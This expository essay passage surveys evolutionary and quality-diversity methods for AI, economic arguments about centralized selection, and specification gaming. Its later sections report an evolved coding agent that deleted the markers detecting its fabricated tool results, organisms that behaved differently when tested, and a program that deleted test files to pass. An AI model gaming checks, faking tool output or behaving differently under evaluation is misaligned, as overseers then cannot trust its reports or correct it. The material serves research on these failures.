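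Mouret and Clune found some evidence that keeping a diverse population can produce better networks than selecting only for performance. They evolved neural networks to detect whether patterns on an eight-pixel "retina" contained an object on both sides. MAP-Elites sorted the networks into a grid by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs of each method, it filled more of the grid than the alternatives, and its best network outperformed the best from an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. The ancestors of successful networks had often come from distant parts of the grid. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary.

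The method "requires numerous fitness evaluations", as Mouret (2018) wrote in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Dividing each dimension into ten ranges produces 1,000 cells with three dimensions and a million with six. A developer can therefore protect only a few kinds of difference.

### Environments that evolve with the agents

MAP-Elites still ranks variants within each cell. A minimal criterion replaces the ranking with a pass mark, and every variant that passes may reproduce. Brant and Stanley applied minimal criteria simultaneously to a population of mazes and a population of networks that solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The mazes became more complex and the networks kept up, although nothing rewarded either for doing so.

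In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) added pressure to improve. POET pairs each environment with its own agent, and they first tested it on obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker.

1. The program starts with flat ground and an untrained walker.
2. When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, the course can produce altered copies, for example with wider gaps or taller stumps.
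3. The program keeps a new course only if the walker that comes with it scores between 50 and 300, so the course is neither hopeless nor trivial. Among the courses that pass, it favors unfamiliar ones.
4. Each walker trains on its own course.
5. The program regularly tries walkers on one another's courses, and a visitor that does better replaces the resident.
6. When there are too many courses, the oldest ones go.

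Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them. To solve a course, a walker had to reach the end with a score of at least 230. On three courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores from five attempts each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. Wang and colleagues then tried a step-by-step curriculum that led straight to each target course, with as much training as POET had used. It often worked on the easiest targets but failed on the harder ones.

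Moving walkers between courses explains much of the difference. In one run, a walker on flat ground had settled into a crouching shuffle. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up and jump. When the program later returned that copy to the flat ground, it replaced the shuffling walker and eventually scored 349. The shuffling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. About half of the attempts to replace a course's current walker succeeded. With transfers turned off, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses.

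The comparison favors POET in one respect, since every target was a course that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. A developer who needs a walker for one particular staircase might wait a long time for a similar staircase to appear. The courses could vary only in gaps, stumps, steps and roughness, so the process was open-ended only within that list. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity and optimization.

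### Populations that adapt their own rewards and opponents

Two DeepMind projects from 2018 and 2019 let a population change part of its own criterion. In one, each Capture the Flag agent had an evolving internal reward, which was a table of values for 13 kinds of scoring event. When an agent copied a stronger one, each value it inherited had a 5 percent chance of rising or falling by a fifth, and the agent then played 1,000 games before it could change again. So Jaderberg and colleagues didn't have to decide by hand how much picking up a flag should count compared with tagging an opponent.

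AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against a changing set of opponents. An agent that trains only against itself can cycle through the same strategies, because A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues addressed this by training a league of twelve agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played most often against the opponents they struggled to beat. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents and looked for flaws in them. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The program periodically saved a copy of an agent as a permanent opponent, and it reset the exploiters periodically so that they would find new lines of attack. After 44 days, the league had produced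 almost 900 distinct players.

The main agents reached the game's Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players. The exploiters were useful because they exposed weaknesses, and they didn't have to be good all-round players to do that. A contest that kept only the best overall player would have removed them.

AlphaStar's designers, like those of the Capture the Flag agents, fixed winning as the final objective. But AlphaStar first learned from recorded human games, which was enough to make it better than 84 percent of players, and its training also penalized it for straying far from human play. The designers did this because random exploration was very unlikely to discover a whole new strategy.

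Training against varied opponents didn't remove every weakness either. Two professional game testers spent six hours on one fixed Capture the Flag map, charted the routes the agents used most, and then beat them consistently by avoiding those routes. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25 percent of the time. Vinyals and colleagues note that their tests, against anonymous opponents online, did not measure how AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly. The computer scientist Dave Churchill told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

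### Language models as judges, and several objectives at once

Lehman and Stanley saw that searching for novelty alone would eventually produce uninteresting results. In a maze, for example, the search can keep producing robots that differ only slightly in where they stop. OMNI, a 2023 system by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, uses a language model to screen out such trivial variations. The system first looks for tasks the agent can currently learn. The language model then classifies these tasks as interesting or not, given what the agent can already do. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

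The model that judges tasks draws on what people have written about what they find worthwhile, so nobody has to define "interesting" in a formula. But the criterion now depends on what the model rates as interesting. It may give a low rating to a task that its training text seldom mentions, even if the task is an essential stepping stone, just as a goal-based score would.

Other successors keep several objectives separate instead of adding them up. In multi-objective quality-diversity search, a cell can hold more than one variant, and a variant stays unless another in the same cell is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose a cell holds three loan models with accuracy and fairness scores of 90 and 60, 85 and 80, and 80 and 70. The third is removed because the second scores higher on both. The first two stay, and the developer can decide later how much accuracy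 to give up for a gain in fairness. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) extends the approach to cases where the developer can't define a grid of cells beforehand.

The same idea has reached the training of language models on human preferences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves that when a developer assumes the wrong model of people's preferences, the amount of data needed to learn them can jump. Guo's response, EvoPref, evolves a population of adapters under several objectives, so that a single model no longer has to suit everyone. Guo compares methods by how much of a 75-cell grid of behaviors they cover, and treats wider coverage as a sign of serving a broader range of values. Coverage is a reasonable measure of variety, but it gives a cell that nobody wants the same weight as one that suits millions of users.

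### Who chooses the differences that matter

One objection to all these methods is that somebody still has to make the important choice. Lehman and Stanley concede that a measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain", just as a fitness function must. In the maze, they defined a robot's behavior as the place where it stopped, because the task was to reach a particular place. When they instead defined it as the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That definition treats robots equally far from the goal as identical, even if they are on opposite sides of it. A robot that reaches a useful stepping stone can therefore fail to count as novel because another robot has already stopped in a dead end at the same distance.

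The loan example has the same weakness. If the developer had sorted models only by number of inputs, B and C would have shared a cell, and C would have replaced B with 84 percent against B's 81. B survived in the grid only because somebody had thought to include income history as a dimension. A developer who knew about the fishing town could easily have found that dimension, but the town's lender has that knowledge and the developer does not.

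I think these methods reduce what the designer has to know, but the designer still has to specify something. Lehman and Stanley tested how precise the description of behavior had to be by laying grids over the hard maze and treating all stopping places in one square as the same. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently with a two-by-two grid, which distinguishes only four behaviors. The designer had to know that location mattered, but not which locations led to the goal, so novelty search required much less knowledge than a good objective function would have.

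Novelty search doesn't need an objective to steer the search, but it still has to check each robot against the goal to determine when to stop. This is easy in a maze, because anyone can see whether the robot has arrived. If the goal is an assistant that gives tactful advice, novelty search makes success no easier to recognize, and its varied archive leaves the developer with more candidates to judge.

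### Whether variety makes a population safer

Novelty search rewards new kinds of harm as readily as new kinds of success. Lehman discusses an office robot that knocks over an expensive vase on its way somewhere. Novelty search would make extra copies of the first robot to break a vase. This is harmless in a simulation, but it rules out pure novelty search for systems that learn among people. The varied programs that evolved in Tierra also included many parasites.

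However, an archive can limit how far a bad variant spreads. In the earlier three-variant example, ordinary selection let the worthless variant take over because it had the highest fitness. If the three variants occupy different cells of a grid, exact copies can't displace anything outside their own cell, and mean intended value stays at its starting level of 3. The protection is weaker once copies change, because an altered copy of the worthless variant may land in another cell and replace a less fit variant there. The protection also fails if all three variants start in the same cell. Even if the archive preserves all three, users still get the worthless one if the developer deploys the elite with the highest fitness.

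The grid also preserves harmful variants. MAP-Elites picks parents evenly from the occupied cells, so in a full grid of 75 cells, it picks any one dangerous elite about 1.3 percent of the time until a better variant replaces it. A developer who made "willingness to deceive" a dimension of the grid would be deliberately keeping the most capable deceiver.

Lehman suggests using quality-diversity search to find a wide range of situations in which a system fails, including rare ones that ordinary testing would miss. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, does this for language models by searching for many different kinds of prompts that provoke unsafe answers. The developer can keep every harmful example in a test collection without letting any of them determine how the deployed system behaves.

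## Can a designer obtain the information that selection generates?

A developer who has never heard of the fishing town won't think to sort loan models by how many months of income they examine. Better data might close that gap, depending on what kind of information is missing. It could be information about rank (which variant best meets a known criterion), aims (what the criterion should be), or change (how conditions have shifted since anyone last checked).

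The four positions disagree about what information a designer lacks. Defenders of designer-set selection think the designer lacks only a ranking of the candidates, which the evaluator supplies. Hayek's followers think a central party learns of changes too late, and that people discover some of their aims only by choosing. Researchers who would learn from human judgments think designers can't state how to trade one aim against another but can infer it from enough cases. Lehman and Stanley think the designer lacks a longer-term ranking, of which candidates will have successful descendants. In their maze experiment, they knew where the exit was, but a robot's closeness to it was a poor guide to whether its descendants would reach it.

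### Selection as Bayesian updating

Statisticians use Bayes' rule to revise beliefs. They multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, and then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. Replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection, has the same form. If xᵢ is the share of variant i, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the population's mean fitness, its share in the next generation is

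**x′ᵢ = xᵢ fᵢ / f̄**

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term. Population shares correspond to prior probabilities, fitness to likelihood, and mean fitness to the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose three models each estimate the probability that a borrower will repay a loan, and the developer copies each model in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The borrower repays.

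| Model | Share before | Probability it gave to repayment | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 26% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 0.12 | 32% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 42% |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A statistician who started with the first column as degrees of belief in the three models would end with the same numbers. The growth regret described earlier is the rate at which a badly matched lineage loses share in this way. According to *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), the amount by which a variant's fitness exceeds the average in continuous time is the rate at which evidence for it accumulates on a logarithmic scale.

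However, the formula works for any definition of fitness. If the developer copied models according to how many loans they approved, the shares would shift just as smoothly toward the most lenient model. The shares would be evidence of which model approves the most loans, but not of whether a lender should want that. This kind of selection shows how models rank on a criterion the developer has already chosen.

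Selection also ranks only the variants that exist. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009), Bayesian updating corresponds to selection without mutation, so a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays there. Under certain technical conditions, Shalizi proves that when every hypothesis is wrong, the weight moves to the least wrong ones. Finding a better hypothesis requires changing the existing ones, which Bayes' rule doesn't cover. Harper adds that fitness can depend on the whole population, while a likelihood in ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't depend on how many people believe the rival hypotheses. When agents play against one another, there may therefore be no fixed ranking to learn.

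Shalizi's proof also requires each hypothesis to have a stable long-run record, which is a problem when the information concerns a change in conditions. Suppose A and B start with equal shares and A leaves twice as many copies as B for ten generations. A then outnumbers B by 1,024 to 1. If conditions reverse and B leaves twice as many copies as A, B needs ten more generations to match A's numbers. In a population of 100, B would probably have disappeared before the reversal. A designer who heard about the new conditions could restore B from storage the same day, so selection has the advantage only when the designer doesn't hear about them.

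### How much one generation can convey

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a developer copies the top ten of 100 variants equally and drops the rest, a parent that could have been any of the 100 must be one of those ten. Cutting the possibilities to a tenth conveys log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Keeping half would convey one bit, and keeping only the best variant would convey about 6.6.

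Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use a more general formula. With wᵢ as relative fitness, as in the Price equation, it is

**C = Σ xᵢ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ**

The ten survivors make up a tenth of the population and have a relative fitness of 10, so C is 0.1 × 10 × log₂(10), which is again 3.3 bits. In the loan example, C is only 0.23 bits.

The 3.3-bit maximum assumes that all variants are equally common at the start, that the survivors get equal numbers of copies, and that the scores are used only to decide which variants to copy. If the scores are noisy, selection conveys less about true quality. The figure also covers only the choice of a single parent, and an observer could learn more from the full result. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten variants from 100, so a list of the survivors can carry up to 44 bits, and a complete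 ranking up to 525.

For a whole population in which each copy has one parent, Hledík and colleagues prove a limit of C times the population size, which here is 332 bits per generation. If 100 copies were made at random, the chance that all of them would come from those ten parents is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which corresponds to 332 bits.

Biologists have argued about the equivalent limit for organisms since the 1990s. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a maximum of about log₂(N/2) bits per generation when each pair has N offspring. With 16 offspring, all the selected traits have to share about three bits. David MacKay had calculated that when offspring mix their parents' genes, the number of bits a population could gain per generation is about the square root of the genome's size in bits, or 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits. Worden replies that this result requires each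 part of the genome to contribute separately to fitness, whereas a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes fails. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued for about one bit per generation in mammals, but its author then reported that a simulation written to check the argument hadn't given the expected results.

Worden's objection applies to programs too. Half of one program is often useless without the other half, so combining two parents, as FunSearch does, may not achieve MacKay's faster rate.

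Hledík and colleagues explain that some older limits were so strict because they came from models that left out chance. In a population of 100, weak selection can build up as much as 100 bits of lasting information for each bit of C, while the harshest selection builds up only one. Much of the effect of harsh selection is to speed up the winner's takeover rather than to determine which variant wins. They also warn that in genetic algorithms, selection beyond a certain strength speeds up early gains but reduces long-run gains, because the population loses variety.

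Other kinds of feedback can convey far more information than a decision to copy or drop. When a language model learns to predict text, each token gives it up to log₂(V) bits, where V is its vocabulary size, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that is up to 16.6 bits per token, or 16,600 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens. A single pass-or-fail reward for an answer of the same length gives at most one bit. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) makes the same comparison between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. But the number of bits doesn't measure how useful the information is. Reinforcement learning works much better on language models than one would expect from these numbers, perhaps because learning whether an answer is right can matter more than learning thousands of bits about its wording.

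Written criticism can include both a score and the reason for it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that if the feedback is enough to work out the reward, learning from it is no harder than learning from the reward alone, and can be much easier. For example, a developer can use a score of 84 percent to rank a loan model. If the criticism adds that the model fails in winter because it reads only three months of income, the developer can also see what to change.

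A designer with a working evaluator doesn't need selection to find out how the variants rank. If the designer scores 100 variants and copies the top ten, all 100 scores are available before any copying, and the copying discards most of that information. Designers can learn something new from selection when fitness depends on things they can't measure themselves, such as customers' reasons for keeping one agent and dropping another.

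### Lange's reply and its modern version

Hayek wrote his 1945 essay largely in response to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, two economists who thought a central planner could run an economy efficiently. Lange's planning board would set prices by trial and error, raising the price of goods in shortage and lowering the price of goods in surplus, so it would not have to know why people wanted them.

A developer could allocate computing power among agents in the same way. Suppose the developer charges 3 credits an hour, and agents ask for 120 hours when only 100 are available. The developer raises the price to 3.5, requests fall to 104, and it raises the price again. It learns how much computing power is worth to the agents' users without asking about anyone's circumstances. This answers part of Hayek's objection, but only because the board still relies on other people's choices. If demand changes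 every hour and the board revises its prices once a week, the prices will usually be out of date. The board also can't set a price for something nobody has thought of offering, like the Walkman before 1979.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, make a bolder claim for the center. They argue that AI can turn much local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and can process far more of it than human managers could. Their model compares a headquarters that owns all the assets with local managers who each own one, such as a café. If local knowledge can't move, local ownership does better. If it can move, central ownership is sure to do better when

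**λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))**

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. Coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that value a manager could get without headquarters. With N = 11 and α = 0.5, headquarters is sure to do better if λ is above 8.8 when K = 2, or above 1.6 when K = 11. Better AI lowers this threshold by raising K.

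Some companies centralized decisions long before language models existed. In the 1980s, a headquarters system at Mrs. Fields Cookies used live traffic forecasts to give store managers instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Starting in 1987, Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. In both companies, headquarters learned of changes quickly enough to act on them.

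Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decision-makers may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, for people with unusual tastes, when a message to the center takes too long, and in turbulent periods. They expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the center to local decision-makers. A franchise's headquarters often knows more than its restaurants about marketing and supply chains, so a restaurant with good AI could do its own forecasting and leave the franchise. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm can support conclusions about command economies.

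*Context Engineering*, an essay by someone who builds AI systems for companies, objects that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat recording knowledge as all-or-nothing, free and lossless. Its example is a startup that spent three years accepting risky contract terms to win customers. An AI system given the company's complete archive would treat those terms as standard. Only someone who lived through those years knows which contracts to ignore, and the archive doesn't record this.

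The missing information is about the company's aims. The archive accurately records what the company did, but not what it would want to do now. More processing power wouldn't fix that, although asking the lawyers might. The essay also gives an example that favors the center. An AI system that combined hundreds of sales conversations found that one group of potential customers kept describing the same unmet need in almost the same words. No salesperson had noticed, because the pattern wasn't visible in any single call.

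### Knowledge that depends on having something at stake

The strongest answer to the planners is that some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose and live with the result. If a developer asks the fishing-town lender which of two loan models she prefers, she may pick the one with the higher national accuracy, but if her own money is at risk, she has a reason to check how each model treats a boat owner in January. Until she checks, she doesn't know the answer, so the developer can't get it by asking her.

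The café model in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig supports this answer. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn the neighborhood's tastes than one whose café belongs to headquarters, because she can still profit from that knowledge if her deal with headquarters falls through. AI may let headquarters copy what a manager knows today while weakening her reason to learn anything new. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that centralization can discourage people from investing in their own skills, but in their model central ownership can still be better if the gains from coordination are large enough.

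This argument shows that the designer needs to observe real choices and can't replace them with a survey. It doesn't prove that buyers should control which AI systems get copied, because a designer could let the lender try both models with her own money, see which she keeps, and use the result in a central criterion. The argument supports full distributed selection only where the designer would lose something important by combining the results, for instance by averaging the fishing town with the rest of the country.

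### What logs and reruns can reveal

Software lets a planner do things that Lange's board could not. A developer can save every prompt, bid and output, return to the same starting point, and let a different agent act. The developer can also measure the damage from an agent's poor early work directly, by rerunning the task without that agent, instead of waiting for bankruptcies to expose it.

This takes many more runs when agents depend on one another. Testing a team of five by removing one agent at a time takes five reruns, while testing every possible combination takes 32. For a team of 20, there are over a million combinations. Prices may then be a practical substitute for experiments the developer doesn't have the resources to run, even though nothing about the agents is secret.

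Nobody can rerun the users, however. Suppose a borrower turns down a loan because her sister has offered to lend her the money. The log records the refusal but not the sister's offer. If the developer reruns the conversation with an agent that asks a better question, the log won't show how the borrower would have answered. The developer could simulate her answer, but it would be a guess based on other people's records. The log also omits everyone who never tried the agent.

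Some users have good reasons to withhold information. A borrower may hide a debt, and a buyer who reveals the most she would pay may end up paying it. AlphaEvolve's customers can keep their evaluators private, so Google can improve their programs without learning much about their businesses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that privacy laws can also prevent a company from pooling data, even when pooling would be efficient.

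### What existing comparisons show

Economy of Minds, the market of language-model agents, comes closest to a test, but none of its baselines has a central planner directing the same specialists with the same budget. Qi and colleagues argue that a central planner would be a bottleneck and a single point of failure, and that its work would grow with the number of agents.

Before the final test, Qi and colleagues also freeze the population and turn off all payments, so a central program could get the same results by following a list of the fixed bids. The experiments therefore show that a market can train a useful team, but not that it uses dispersed information better than a planner would.

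Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which groups of language-model agents often fail to beat one strong agent. Those studies compare many agents with one, so they don't show whether a group does better under a planner or a market. The evidence from retail is also indirect. Single-store businesses' share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007, but chains may have grown because they could buy goods more cheaply rather than because they knew more. Walmart also planned inside a market, where its customers could shop elsewhere.

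### A test that would settle more

A better experiment would give a market and a planner the same agents, reward and computing budget, and spread private information among the agents. Suppose 20 agents each serve one simulated customer and share 100 hours of computing time. Only the agent serving a customer knows that customer's deadline and how much the customer would gain from more computing time. The experimenters know this information for every customer, so they can calculate the total value the customers receive.

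In one version, the agents bid for hours. In another, each agent sends a short report to a planner, which assigns the hours. A third version uses Lange's method of adjusting prices. Writing reports, reading them and bidding all draw on the same budget. Each version also determines which agents are copied, and all versions run for the same number of generations.

An equal split of the hours gives a lower reference point, and the best allocation the experimenters can calculate from all the facts gives an upper one. If the equal split is worth 600 and the best allocation is worth 1,000, a market that reaches 900 has closed 75 percent of the gap, and a planner that reaches 840 has closed 60 percent.

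The experimenters could then look for the cause of any difference. If the planner catches up when agents are allowed to send longer reports, the problem was communication. They could change the deadlines halfway through to see which version adapts faster. They could also give agents a reason to exaggerate by rewarding them only for their own customer's results. The finance test in Economy of Minds used twenty tasks, which would be far too few here. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 60 percent success rate from a 50 percent one takes about 390 tasks for each version.

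Simulated customers have fixed wants, so this design can test for information about rank and change but not about aims. To test for information about aims, the experimenters would need real people who first tell the planner in detail what they want, then spend their own money on agents over several weeks. If people were as happy to keep the agents the planner chose as the ones they bought for themselves, having something at stake would matter less than Hayek's followers believe.

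## What happens when the criterion is wrong

A designer who lacks information about people's aims will write a criterion that is partly wrong, and researchers have observed the results for more than 30 years. In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He selected them for their average speed over the ground during a ten-second life, hoping they would evolve legs or a snakelike crawl. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to keep moving. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring its speed.

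*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this story and 31 others, chosen from 90 that researchers sent in. Another is about GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. In one experiment, GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the files, and the test gave every program full marks when the files were missing. The other programs were still broken but now scored as well as a working one, so selecting by score no longer favored better programs.

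Charles Ofria's case is closer to the worry about AI systems that evade control. He was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to block any mutation that made them replicate faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Harris's model predicts the same outcome for AI systems that gain copies by deceiving evaluators, and Ofria's organisms reached it without understanding the test.

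Ofria then randomized the inputs, which only partly worked. An organism that performed a speed-boosting task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then use the task to replicate faster. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

Researchers sent in their most surprising results, so the collection can't show how common such results are. Still, Lehman and colleagues think the field's most common surprise is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what they actually selected. Fixing one gap can expose another. When William Punch evolved low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms for a group of physicists, the search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search produced an arrangement that broke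 a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models can now write the variants, but the problem remains. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test score. Its system starts with one coding agent, built around a frozen language model, and repeats four steps.

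1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring high scores and agents with few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The system tries the new agent on 10 coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the leading agents get another 140.
4. Any agent that still works enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

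The first agent solved 20 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which require changes to Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, as one would expect from Lehman and Stanley's argument about stepping stones.

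The gains extended beyond the tests used for selection. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's result. Later systems have scored higher on SWE-bench. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a comparison in which one of them reached 71.0 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent. The criterion seems to have been reasonably good for coding ability.

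A different criterion went wrong when Zhang and colleagues used their system to evolve agents that didn't invent tool results. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If those markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could earn one point for making no false reports and a second if every call to the model used a tool.

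In 150 rounds, the best honest agent scored 1.67 out of 2 and only partly solved the problem. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after two modifications to its lineage. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. With no markers to copy, the model could invent as many results as before without the check detecting any.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of exploit was more common when the code was visible. They could see what had happened because the archive keeps every change. Without intervention, though, the system would have favored the wrong agent. It picks parents roughly in proportion to their scores, so if both agents had the same number of children, the perfect scorer would be about 1.2 times as likely as the honest runner-up to be picked next.

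Lehman distinguishes two failures that a bad criterion can cause. In reward hacking, a variant raises its score without achieving the goal, as the agent without markers did. A negative side effect is damage a variant does while achieving the goal, because the criterion doesn't penalize it. Patching the test can close a loophole, but a side effect can occur even when every measurement is correct.

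### Language models in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* how much an unmeasured trait can change even when nothing is wrong with the measurement. They set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts.

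Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, agents paid only for wrong answers, at 500 each, and in the other they paid only for output, at 1 per token. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same language model rewrote the prompts and was told only to vary them.

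Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no feedback or memory, so an agent couldn't work out what earned payments and adjust. Only the mix of prompts in the population could change.

A third, neutral condition had no money. Two randomly chosen agents left each round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

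| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The payment rules explain why selection was so strong. In the first market, an agent breaks even at 80 percent accuracy. At the initial 37 percent, it loses an average of 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. In the second market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. At the initial average of 309, it also goes bankrupt in about five rounds. At the final average of 160, it still loses 60 units a round, so agents were still under pressure to write less when the experiment ended.

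Where errors were heavily penalized, the surviving prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. Where token use was heavily penalized, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with a token penalty, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

The neutral condition shows the transmission part of the Price equation by itself. Accuracy rose by 29 points in that condition, perhaps because the language model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, but with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. If rewriting also tended to raise accuracy in the other conditions, selection in the token market did more damage than the 27-point fall suggests, because it also offset the gain from rewriting. Rewriting may also explain some of the gain in the accuracy market, but it probably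 added less there than in the neutral condition, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average and the neutral condition replaced two.

By Lehman's definitions, the fall in accuracy looks more like a side effect than reward hacking, because the agents did use fewer tokens and did not break any test. But the loss is serious, since an arithmetic service exists to give correct answers.

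### Correlated response

Nothing in the token market punished accuracy. It fell because agents that wrote less also got more answers wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, and it was between 0.78 and 0.82 within each condition. Biologists call a change of this kind a correlated response, and Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published the standard equation for it in 1983. For two traits, with token use as trait 1 and accuracy as trait 2, it is

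**Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂**

**Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂**

The left side is the change in each trait's average over one generation. Each β is a selection gradient, the change in relative fitness when its trait rises by one unit and the other trait stays the same. G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the heritable variances of the two traits, and G₁₂ is their heritable covariance.

The result follows from the selection part of the Price equation. Suppose relative fitness w is linear in two traits, z₁ and accuracy z₂, so that w = 1 + β₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + β₂(z₂ − z̄₂). The covariance of w with accuracy is then β₁ times the covariance of the two traits, plus β₂ times the variance of accuracy. This is the whole change in mean accuracy if copies are exact. Otherwise, only the inherited part of the variances and covariance contributes to the change.

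Suppose that in a population of AI systems, token use has a standard deviation of 100 tokens, accuracy has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If both traits are fully heritable, G₁₁ is 10,000, G₂₂ is 900, and G₁₂ is 0.8 × 100 × 30, or 2,400. Suppose also that each extra token lowers relative fitness by 0.002 and that accuracy has no direct effect on fitness.

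- Token use changes by 10,000 × (−0.002), a fall of 20 tokens.
- Accuracy changes by 2,400 × (−0.002), a fall of 4.8 points.

A developer could hold accuracy steady by rewarding it. The reward needs a selection gradient of 4.8/900, or about 0.0053 per point, and it raises token use by 2,400 × 4.8/900, or 12.8. Token use then falls by only 7.2 a generation instead of 20. Almost two-thirds of the original saving had come from agents that skipped useful work.

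These figures apply to a single generation, because selection changes the variances and the covariance. The correlation of 0.82 isn't a direct estimate of G, since it compares how agents behaved rather than what they passed on. It probably arises because language models do long multiplication better when they write out the steps. If the agents had calculators, the correlation might largely disappear, and the same token penalty would do much less harm.

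Pilgrim and colleagues picked the task because researchers already knew about this correlation. A developer usually won't know about such correlations in advance. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect few people would have thought to measure.

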